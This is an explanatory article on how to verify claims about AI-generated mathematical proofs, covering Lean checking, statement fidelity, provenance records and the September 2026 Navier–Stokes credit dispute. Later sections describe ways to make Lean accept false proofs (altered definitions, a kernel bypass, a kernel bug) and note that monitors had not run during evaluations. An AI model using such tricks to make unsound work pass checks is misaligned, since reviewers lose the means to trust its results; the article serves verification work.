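# Verifying claims about unpublished AI-generated proofs, and the provenance records that would allow it

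## What a laboratory claims when it says its model found a proof

An AI-generated proof is a mathematical proof written entirely or largely by a language model. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that build the strongest models announced such proofs for problems that had been open for decades. Some of the proofs came from models that nobody outside the company could use. Outsiders can usually check a proof once the company releases it, but they have much less evidence about how it was produced, such as whether a person pointed the model towards the idea, what text the model had been trained on or given, when the work began, and how many attempts failed. A provenance record consists of the documents and data needed to answer those questions.

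### Proofs, models and the machinery around them

A proof is a sequence of statements ending in the theorem, each of which follows logically from axioms, known theorems or earlier statements. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Software generally does the checking because there are so many steps.

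In most recent cases that software is Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and a proof written in it is called a Lean formalization. Taylor's *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) calls Lean the most popular language of its type among mathematicians and gives Mathlib, a large shared library of formally verified mathematics, as the main reason to use it. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The kernel could itself contain a bug, so Lean's developers advise also running a proof through several checkers written by different people, as Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026).

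A prompt is the text that starts or redirects a model's work, and a transcript is the full sequence of inputs and outputs in one run. An agent is a model run that works through many steps and can use tools or message other runs. A harness is the program that calls the model, splits up the work and collects the results. A log is the machine-kept record of all the runs, with times, model versions, tool calls and the origin of each message. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, a team of agents finished the Lean proof in a little under two weeks and produced about six billion tokens (word fragments). Their harness was built on the company's Claude Code tool, and they ran on an unreleased internal research model, meaning one that only its developer can run.

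Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, distinguish three ways of using AI that are all described as "the AI proved the theorem". In the first, a researcher gives the model a problem, perhaps with references or a partial derivation, and gets back a candidate proof. In the second, the researcher and the model exchange conjectures and objections, with the researcher choosing directions and catching errors. In the third, a harness runs the search in an automatic loop, and much of the human effort goes into designing the search and the tests that a candidate has to pass.

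### Seven assertions in one sentence

The hypothetical sentence "our model proved X on its own in four days" condenses a familiar kind of announcement. A reader who accepts it accepts seven separate claims.

| Assertion | Can the proof text alone confirm it? | Where further evidence would have to come from |
|---|---|---|
| The proof is correct | Yes | None needed |
| It proves the announced statement | Yes, given a competent reader | A comparison of the formal statement with the announced one |
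| The result is new | No | The published literature |
| No person steered the model | No | Prompts and transcripts |
| The work began and ended when stated | No | A dated log |
| The model did not draw on other people's unpublished work | No | Training data, retrieved documents and the drafts in question |
| The laboratory did not pick the result from many failures | No | A log of all runs, including those on other problems |

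Correctness is the easiest part of the claim to verify, because others can check it without trusting the laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, found with the company's model Claude. Instead of a paper, he posted a four-page note (Maier, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) and the proof as some 17 million lines of Lean source code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the library, and several checkers, written by different authors in different programming languages, had accepted it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) documents a further check of all 175,187 modules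 on servers at the University of Waterloo and supplies the scripts so that anyone can repeat it.

The next assertion depends on statement fidelity, which means that the formal statement Lean checked matches the theorem the laboratory announced. This was easy to check for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already held a statement that experts had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed the match. For other theorems, a person may have to read the code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

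A proof alone cannot show that it is new, because novelty depends on what was published before. Outsiders can search the literature without the laboratory's help, and they have caught mistakes that way. Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reports that one proof from the start-up Axiom Math was a literature search result presented as original. The Decoder, drawing on notes by the mathematician Terence Tao, reports several similar cases among the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In these cases, an AI was thought to have solved an open problem until someone found the solution in print. For an earlier Claude result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic says that subagents (helper runs) downloaded 54 papers to check that nobody had made the finding before. Still, a search that finds no earlier proof is weaker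 evidence of novelty than an error-free proof check is of correctness.

A laboratory makes an autonomy claim when it states that a model found a proof without mathematical help from people. Human steering is any human act during the work that makes the model more likely to reach the proof, from a hint to a choice among drafts. An autonomy claim can be true even when people steered the model. Anthropic reports, for example, that encouragement seems to have helped Claude get past some initial skepticism about making progress. Encouragement contains no mathematics, but Claude might have made no progress without it.

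Alpöge did not claim that Claude found the Riemann proof autonomously. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he directed the search, first in an easier setting and then in another that seemed to let him combine two ideas, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion towards the end of the argument. All 17 million lines could be the same if Claude had directed the search and Alpöge had supplied the suggestion.

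Dates are slightly easier to verify, because a released file shows that the proof existed by the day of release. The file doesn't show how long before that day someone had the key idea, so a claim such as "in four days" depends on the word of whoever timed the work.

A model may have drawn on other people's unpublished work through contamination, meaning that a solution, or ideas leading to it, was in its training data or in something else it could read. Outsiders can compare a proof with the published literature, but not with drafts they have never seen. A close resemblance to a private draft would be suspicious, though two groups that start from the same published strategy will also produce similar work. Even the laboratory may not know whether its model drew on unpublished work. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which announces a result on the equations of fluid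 motion, OpenAI considers it unlikely but "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from two other researchers' use of its products helped improve its models.

A proof that a model found on its first attempt may be identical to one it found on its thousandth, but the two are very different evidence about the model. Tao ranks the bias against reporting failures among the biggest obstacles to judging the true success rate of AI tools. He points out that a group whose tool makes no real progress on an open problem has little incentive to report that, and that news of the failure would spread less widely than news of a success. An honest count would include the failed runs on the same problem and the other problems that the laboratory tried and dropped.

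### Why a proof outlives its history

A proof's validity depends only on whether each step follows from what comes before it. A hostile reader with the file and a checker can therefore verify it as well as the author can. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) state the general principle that where mathematicians share standards of rigorous proof, the validity of a conclusion is independent of the circumstances of its discovery.

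The same independence makes the history hard to recover. Very different histories can produce the same text, so nobody can infer from the text alone which one took place. Good mathematical writing obscures the history further, because authors cut false starts and reorder the argument. Traces such as unusual notation or a telling citation may survive, but they can only raise questions about the history, not settle them. Someone can still check a released proof in fifty years, but nobody can examine a run later if its transcript wasn't kept.

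"Unpublished" can refer to the proof, the model or the history of the work. If the proof is unpublished, outsiders cannot check even whether it is correct. If only the model is unreleased, they can check the proof but cannot give the model the same task to see whether it succeeds again. If the history is unpublished, they can still check the proof but must take the laboratory's word about steering, dates, sources and failures. In its fluid-motion release, OpenAI published the proof in prose and in Lean, kept the model internal, and gave its own summary of the history.

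Publishing one of the three does not supply the others. If OpenAI opened that model to everyone and it proved the theorem again, unaided and without access to the published proof, that would be strong evidence of what the model can do, but it would not show what the staff did the first time.

### Why the history now matters

Mathematics did without provenance records for a long time. People sometimes consulted letters and notebooks to settle priority disputes, but the acceptance of a theorem did not depend on them. Because only people wrote proofs, a sound paper was also fair evidence that its author understood the subject. Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written without any AI and one generated entirely by a model. They accept that a paper's origin need not affect the knowledge it provides. But if a model generated the paper, readers can no longer presume that the people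 behind it understand the subject. That loss may not matter to someone who only wants to use the theorem.

How a model found a proof matters a good deal to anyone trying to measure what AI can do. OpenAI stated that it released the fluid-motion result to report on the progress of its models, and that it did not intend to claim the million-dollar prize attached to the problem. As a measure of that progress, the theorem is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions under which the model produced it.

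In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof. They posted ten lemmas, small theorems used to prove larger ones, from papers they had not yet released. In their own trials the best public models had proved two, and outside groups that linked several models together managed only one more, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI's entry appeared to get five right and Google DeepMind's six, and together the two companies may have solved eight at least in part. Stronger unreleased models, better harnesses or undisclosed help from mathematicians could explain the gap. Google's team reported "absolutely no human intervention", but nobody could confirm this from the answers alone. For the second round, the organizers asked to run any non-public model themselves because otherwise, team member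 Mohammed Abouzaid said, "it's not clear what we're testing".

Credit also depends on the proof's history. An anonymous Belgian researcher, in *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), objects that OpenAI's manuscript lists "OPENAI" as its only author, so readers cannot tell where the strategy came from or what the staff and the agents each contributed. Publication dates usually settle priority, the question of who had a result first, but they settle less when two groups work at the same time and one has heard rumours of the other's progress. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the timeline in that case would take a while to sort out, although the proofs had already passed formal verification. Tian and Narayanan think the emphasis on individual priority may fade as producing results becomes more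 automated, and that credit may shift towards the people who formulate problems and who check and explain the answers. Even if that happens, readers would still need to know who did each of these things.

Referees, the experts who judge papers for journals, have a more practical reason to want to know which parts of a paper a model wrote: it gives them some idea where to look for errors. Many AI-generated papers arrive without a formal proof. Of the 722 that OpenAI released in October 2026, around 45% came with some Lean code, and Xena notes that three of the others have since been removed from the company's collection because of a sign error. Models also make mistakes that a referee may not expect from a person. They may cite a known result as though it were stronger than it is, Scientific American reported after the first round of First Proof, or make a serious error in the middle of a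 long, dull calculation, where it is easy to miss.

Hadari and Koberda write that in late September 2026 a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. As he read, he came to suspect that a model had generated all of it. A line at the bottom disclosed help from AI, but it was too vague for him to tell whether the mathematician had supplied the idea and then read the result line by line, or had done neither.

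## The Navier–Stokes dispute of September 2026

The fluid-motion proof that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026 started a public dispute that was unresolved five weeks later. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who published the Riemann proof that November, had spent about a year on closely related equations. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and announced their results about twelve hours before OpenAI did, according to Quanta Magazine. With the papers, Buckmaster published a four-page statement about his dealings with OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, replied with his own account. Lean had accepted both sides' proofs, so they argued about the proofs' history, including what OpenAI's staff had heard, what the staff had told their agents, and whether drafts that the pair had put into an OpenAI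 product could have influenced the model.

### The theorem, and what "forced" means

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid of constant density they read

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure (divided by the density), ν the viscosity, or internal friction, and f any force acting from outside. The Millennium Prize problem asks whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed grows without bound in a finite time. A forced blowup uses the term f, and an unforced one sets it to zero. Setting ν to zero instead gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

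OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, constructs a forced blowup for every positive viscosity. The fluid starts at rest, and its speed grows without bound while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The force has to be smooth, because an infinitely strong force would make the result trivial.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes result. According to Quanta Magazine, it combines infinitely many "layers", each a well-behaved solution, into a cascade that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force may not be smooth. By 2023 the two had obtained a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Buckmaster and Alpöge made the force smooth for Euler, and OpenAI's agents did so for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, while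 OpenAI's announcement mentions neither Córdoba nor Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI had faced a similar complaint in August, when three mathematicians objected to its presentation of ten earlier results. eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts and statements from the dispute, quotes one of the three as accusing the company of "running roughshod" over earlier work.

The official problem comes in four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while C and D describe a breakdown and allow a force. OpenAI proved C and D. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts usually write the problem without the force, so some may feel that the proof uses a loophole. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign of how the company rated the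 result against the prize's criteria, but that is a guess about motives. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta that he was thrilled it had been solved.

### The dates

Most of the dates come from one party or the other.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who gives the date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain a forced Euler blowup | Buckmaster |
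| 22 August | They verify it in Lean | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI staff hear that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launch their agents | OpenAI |
| 2 September | Alpöge contacts an OpenAI employee | Bubeck |
| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | The agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof after about 88 hours | OpenAI |
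| 6 September | OpenAI finishes the Lean check; Buckmaster and Bubeck speak twice | OpenAI for the check, Buckmaster for the calls |
| 7 September | Buckmaster posts the pair's results and his statement at 11:58 p.m. New York time | Public record |
| 8 September | OpenAI posts its proof and its account; Bubeck replies to Buckmaster | Public record |

OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on forced Euler, so it does not dispute the August dates. Its own figures are also consistent. A launch on the afternoon or evening of Tuesday 1 September, followed by 88 hours of search and 17 of formalization, would end between midnight and nine on Sunday morning. By Buckmaster's account, OpenAI asked at 12:45 that day whether he could talk. But this consistency doesn't prove when OpenAI sent the first prompt, and nobody outside the company can yet confirm the time.

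### How OpenAI describes the run

OpenAI says it ran its new model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message other agents in their group. For Navier–Stokes, staff suggested versions A and B to some groups and C and D to others.

Staff also gave the system problems they considered easier, including the unforced Euler question. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours, which surprised the company. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and put the Euler solution in their prompts. They encouraged the groups of agents to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to combine each group's most useful insights, and wrote follow-up prompts from the result. The group that found the proof had received this kind of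 guidance. Staff also switched the agents during the run to a further trained version of the model when it became available. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did the Lean formalization.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million of the whole effort's 4.9 million messages and about 130 billion of its roughly 300 billion output tokens. OpenAI does not say how its agents fared on the other Millennium problems, although more than half of the tokens went to work other than Navier–Stokes. Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports a company estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, which gives an idea of what a rerun might cost.

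### "Very little human input"

Bubeck first described the proof to Alpöge in a text message, writing that an internal model produced it "with very little human input". He has confirmed that a screenshot of the message is genuine, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*.

Buckmaster writes that on the first call OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that the model had received only the problem statement. During the call, colleagues sent Bubeck corrections over their internal chat. In the longer account that emerged, a whole team had worked on the problem and tried several things. The team had started with the unforced problem and set the model to work on easier ones, including Euler. Someone had prompted Codex to write the prompt that Buckmaster saw. The team had also used an enormous amount of computing power.

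OpenAI's published account agrees with much of Buckmaster's version, including the easier problems, the move to Navier–Stokes after the Euler result, the use of Codex to write up insights for other groups, and the scale of the run. These points are well supported, and "simply given the problem statement" is a poor description of what happened. Some early coverage was even less accurate. Scientific American attributed to Buckmaster the claim that OpenAI had finished the job with a single prompt, but his statement does not say that.

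Bubeck's phrase could still be fair in the narrower sense that no person supplied any mathematics. None of the acts OpenAI lists requires a person to do so, and Bubeck says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully. But several of the acts count as human steering. Staff decided that the Euler solution made Navier–Stokes the most promising target, and they arranged for ideas from one group to reach another. Their lack of expertise also would not have stopped them from passing on a hint they had heard elsewhere.

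### The rumour and the first prompt

Both sides agree that OpenAI began its attempt after receiving information from outside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed that rumours about Anthropic's models had prompted it. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) quotes his post: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Buckmaster writes that he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and for some time got no direct answer. He says the parties eventually agreed that OpenAI had sent it in the previous few days, after information about his work had reached the company. This is consistent with OpenAI's date of 1 September.

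It is harder to determine how much the rumour revealed. A competitor who heard only that someone had solved a Millennium problem would learn that the effort might succeed, while one who heard that someone was close to breaking Navier–Stokes with a smooth force would also learn which approach to try. Buckmaster thinks this information was valuable because nobody gets to the forced approach in a few days by giving a model the problem statement, and he knew of almost no one else working on it. He writes that hearing the word "forced" on the call was "a bright red flag".

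From what is known, the rumour appears to have been too garbled to help. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at the research group Epoch AI, tried to trace it, and eChai Ventures reproduces his posts. None of the OpenAI employees spreading it could point to a source outside the company. Glazer later heard that the original rumour was that Claude had proved two conjectures "true", Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. For Navier–Stokes, "true" would normally mean that flows stay smooth, the opposite of a blowup. A team that had heard only this would have learned nothing about forcing.

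Glazer was tracing gossip, though, and the mathematics team may have known more than the people spreading it. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that someone had passed information about their progress to OpenAI. Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, called it unfair to suggest that OpenAI had trained on the pair's inputs. But he also wrote, without giving a source in his post, that the company's AI had pursued a path based partly on rumours of a promising strategy.

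The agents could also have arrived at forcing without any leak. Versions C and D allow a force, and OpenAI says it assigned them to some groups. A cached copy of the internet could well have included the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster reported that the team started on the unforced problem, which may fit this explanation if the groups on C and D began later or if he was told about the groups on A and B. The dated prompts to each group would show which was the case.

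OpenAI appears to have moved its agents to Navier–Stokes close to the time Buckmaster emailed the company, on Thursday 3 September. If the Euler agents started with the others on Tuesday afternoon or evening, their 50 hours ended on Thursday evening or early on Friday. In his email, which he has published, Buckmaster named no equation or method, but he said that the rumour was probably about him. Because he specializes in fluid dynamics, a reader could have guessed the subject. He quotes a friendly reply from the same day that offered computing power and asked for details so that the two sides could avoid competing. The part he quotes does not mention that OpenAI's agents had already been running for about two days. OpenAI says that it moved the agents because of the Euler result, which would have been reason enough. It is not public whether the people who made that decision knew about the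 email, or whether the person who answered it knew about the run.

### The drafts in Codex

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. OpenAI's team also used Codex, but that does not mean it had access to their sessions. Buckmaster asked whether the new model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. He writes that he was told the model did not look up user data, and that he got no answer when he asked again about training.

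OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the model ran on high-security clusters without live web access. According to The Next Web, he also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. That makes it less clear what monitoring records from this run would contain, although OpenAI said in its announcement that monitoring was in place.

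Text can also influence a model through training, without anyone looking it up during the run. On 8 September OpenAI said that it could not rule out a contribution from de-identified usage data, which can still contain the mathematics from a draft. The next evening the company made a much stronger claim to The New York Times. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes it as saying that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the last two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

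OpenAI may have checked its records between the two statements, but it does not explain in the quoted sentence how it knew. The claim is also limited to two months, which would cover the breakthrough in August but not the rest of a year's work, and it mentions Buckmaster's prompts but not Alpöge's.

The type of account also matters. Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' inputs or outputs by default, and that people with personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. Live Science could not establish which kind of agreement covered Buckmaster's use. He says he paid for his group's tools from his research funds, but that does not show which kind he had. The pair could resolve part of this uncertainty by publishing their account types and settings.

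OpenAI disclosed that its model had been in training since 28 August, and Buckmaster took this as an admission that it had used training data from after his result. The disclosure doesn't establish that, because the text used could have been written earlier. It doesn't rule out newer text either. Staff updated the model during the run, so a full answer about the training data would have to cover both versions.

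### How alike the proofs are

A close match with an unpublished draft would be the strongest sign that ideas had leaked, but OpenAI's descriptions of the resemblance differ. Its announcement says the proofs "differ significantly", and Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. In a press briefing the same day, Bubeck said the company's Euler proof used totally different means from the pair's. For Navier–Stokes, however, Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to the pair's. Bubeck denied that the pair's prompts or proofs had played any part.

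According to eChai Ventures, when Alpöge began reading OpenAI's published proof, he thought it looked less like the Euler proof he and Buckmaster had just released than like another proof of theirs that was still unreleased. If others confirmed this, it would be worth taking seriously, because a match with an unreleased proof is harder to explain by ordinary reading of published work. But it was a first impression from an interested party, in a light-hearted post that also gave OpenAI credit for "coming clean" about the usage data.

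Both groups built on publicly available papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which explains much of the similarity. Terence Tao, who had seen the pair's papers before their release, saw no obstacle in principle to extending the method to Navier–Stokes. It is also not strange that the two groups finished within weeks of each other, since a group that included Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced an unforced Euler result, reached by another route, within three hours of the pair's release. Tao noted that this result still lacked a rigorous proof of stability.

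### The calls of 6 September

The argument over authorship concerns two private calls between Buckmaster, Bubeck and another OpenAI mathematician, neither of which included Alpöge. Buckmaster says he heard two proposals. In one, the pair would post their Euler result and OpenAI would post Navier–Stokes a day later. In the other, he alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that an OpenAI model had resolved the problem. He writes that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author.

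Bubeck says he "never ever" asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. In his account, they were discussing whether Buckmaster could be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. He thought it inappropriate for a competitor's employee to author OpenAI's work. He also says the pair had admitted to using internal Anthropic models on Euler, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. Buckmaster says the collaboration was purely personal and involved neither employer.

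These versions are closer than the headlines suggested. Both men recall a discussion about Buckmaster writing up OpenAI's theorem without Alpöge. They differ on whether Bubeck was making a demand, and perhaps on which paper he meant. In the post that eChai Ventures reproduces, Alpöge writes that he heard a "loud convo in the hallway", including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. Altman says only that OpenAI offered to suggest that the pair receive the prize.

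Buckmaster told OpenAI that he would go public if it released the result as proposed. He writes that the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says he was responding to slander and to a threat to take unfounded accusations to the press. He has apologized for his choice of words and says he took them back immediately.

### What has come out since

Outsiders have the proof and OpenAI's own summary of the run. OpenAI says that during the talks it also offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used, and Bubeck made a similar offer in his first message to Alpöge. That counts in the company's favour, but a private offer to the other party does not let anyone else check the prompts.

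In his statement, written before he had seen OpenAI's proof, Buckmaster said that he did not know what the model had done or whether it had used the pair's data. "I am not accusing anyone of anything," he added. But on 8 September, after reading OpenAI's account of the run, he publicly asked whether it was ethical to use customers' data to try to scoop them. By 13 October, The Week's *Proof* (2026) was summarizing press commentary in which the mathematicians said that OpenAI had "ripped off" their unpublished work. Buckmaster had not made that charge in his original statement, and OpenAI still denied it.

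The Next Web wrote in September that no independent process had tested the competing accounts, and it listed the agents' logs among the things that could settle the dispute. OpenAI does not appear to have released its prompts or logs since then, and no outside examination of them is known. Live Science reported that Buckmaster had called for an independent investigation, but his statement contains no such call.

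| Disputed point | Evidence now public | Record that would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI sent its first prompt | OpenAI says 1 September; Buckmaster was told "the past few days" | The first prompt, with a date that the company could not have changed later |
| What the team knew about the pair's work | OpenAI cites a rumour of two solved problems; Buckmaster cites tips that someone had passed on information | The team's internal messages from late August to 5 September |
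| Whether staff pointed the agents towards forcing | OpenAI says it gave versions C and D to separate groups; Buckmaster heard that work began on the unforced problem | Every prompt to the Navier–Stokes groups, with its date and author |
| How much people steered the run | Bubeck's "very little human input"; OpenAI's own list of interventions | The same prompts, plus the Codex sessions that merged the groups' insights |
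| Whether staff or agents saw the drafts | Denials from OpenAI, Bubeck and Brown | Access logs for the pair's accounts, and a list of everything the agents retrieved |
| Whether the drafts influenced the model through training | "Cannot rule out" on 8 September; "impossible" for two months of Buckmaster's prompts on 9 September | The pair's account types and settings, and the training data for both versions of the model |
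| Whether the proof contains the pair's unpublished ideas | The released proofs; Bubeck's remarks on method; Alpöge's first impression | The pair's dated drafts, including the unreleased Euler proof, for a specialist to compare |
| Whether OpenAI asked to exclude Alpöge, and from which paper | Conflicting accounts from Buckmaster and Bubeck | A recording or notes made during the calls, and any written offers |

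## What checking the proof can show, and what it cannot

The Lean checks could not settle the Navier–Stokes dispute because a successful check guarantees only that one formal statement follows from a short list of axioms.

### From the statement to the axioms

A Lean check starts from a formal statement. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the error. An error that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean then accepts a proof of the wrong statement.

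The statement depends on definitions, which can be much longer than the statement. Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who writes Xena, had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the classification false.

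Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. Its kernel works out the object's type and checks that it matches the statement. This check can take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not vouch for the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

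The last step is to list the axioms, the statements that Lean accepts without proof. An author can add new ones, or write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Lean has a command that prints every axiom a theorem depends on, including any such gap. Ordinary mathematics needs only three:

- *propext* makes logically equivalent statements equal.
- *Quot.sound* lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they identify 1/2 with 2/4.
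- *Classical.choice* picks an element from any collection that has one.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. The list of axioms can also change even if the file stays the same. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a one-line theorem about even numbers that began to depend on *Classical.choice* after a move from Lean 4.35.0 to 4.36.0. A provenance record should therefore name the Lean release.

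Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* tests these safeguards with seven tiny files that all compile. One contains no trick, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as a prime number. The axiom list exposes two of the tricks, and a second check of the finished proof exposes another, which had bypassed the kernel. The remaining three change the definitions and pass every automated check, so only a person who reads the definitions will notice them.

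Kernel bugs are a real risk. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus short proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers have since fixed it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, count "regress" among the fatal weaknesses of automated proof, since the checker must itself be checked. In practice, this risk is now small for a proof that several checkers have accepted. Breitner counts 36 Lean checkers and has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. He also wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, and that checker comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is harder to answer, because no checker can determine whether the formal statement is what the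 author meant to prove.

### Whether the formal statement is the announced theorem

Two different formal statements can fit the same headline. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ > 0. A formalization on Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, proves the weaker result that, for every constant C, some large sets have more than n^(1+C/log log n) pairs. This still refutes what Erdős wrote in 1946, and the package's description says that it is weaker than OpenAI's result. A reader who saw only "unit distance conjecture disproved, checked in Lean" would not know which theorem Lean had checked.

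The formal statement may also cover only part of a paper. One of the papers OpenAI released in October claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but Xena points out that the Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. A newer case concerns spaces with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI's six manuscripts also claim that there are infinitely many.

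A table can prevent this confusion. The one in *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) lists the statements that the paper's Lean code proves, the name of each formal version, and any difference in form. For example, Lean proves the main theorem as stated, but one formal definition requires a graph of degree at least 7 where the paper requires 5.

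Someone still has to compare the definitions with the mathematics. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) formalizes a result from quantum complexity theory. The project team and one of the mathematicians behind the original paper read the top-level theorem and every definition beneath it, down to Lean's primitives, looking for weakened conclusions and extra assumptions. A separate program confirmed that the theorem Lean had proved matched the target statement. A record of such an audit would name the people who did it and the exact version they read.

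Even when a Lean statement faithfully expresses the written theorem, checking the Lean proof does not show that the prose proof published beside it is correct. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds when the code compiles, even if the code uses a different argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, find that the Lean version of OpenAI's blowup proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but readers cannot use the Lean check as evidence that each step of the prose is sound. How closely OpenAI's proof resembles Buckmaster and Alpöge's work may depend on which version a specialist compares. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result concerns arbitrary texts, and a specialist can still compare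 one statement with its translation.

### The Connes rigidity objection

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from an unreleased model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. From an infinite group Γ one can build an algebra of operators, the group von Neumann algebra L(Γ), which usually loses much of the information about Γ. Alain Connes conjectured that L(Γ) loses none of it if Γ is ICC (every conjugacy class except that of the identity is infinite) and has property (T), a strong form of rigidity in the way the group can act on spaces. That is, if L(Γ) is isomorphic to L(Λ) (the same up to relabelling) for another group Λ, then Γ is isomorphic to Λ.

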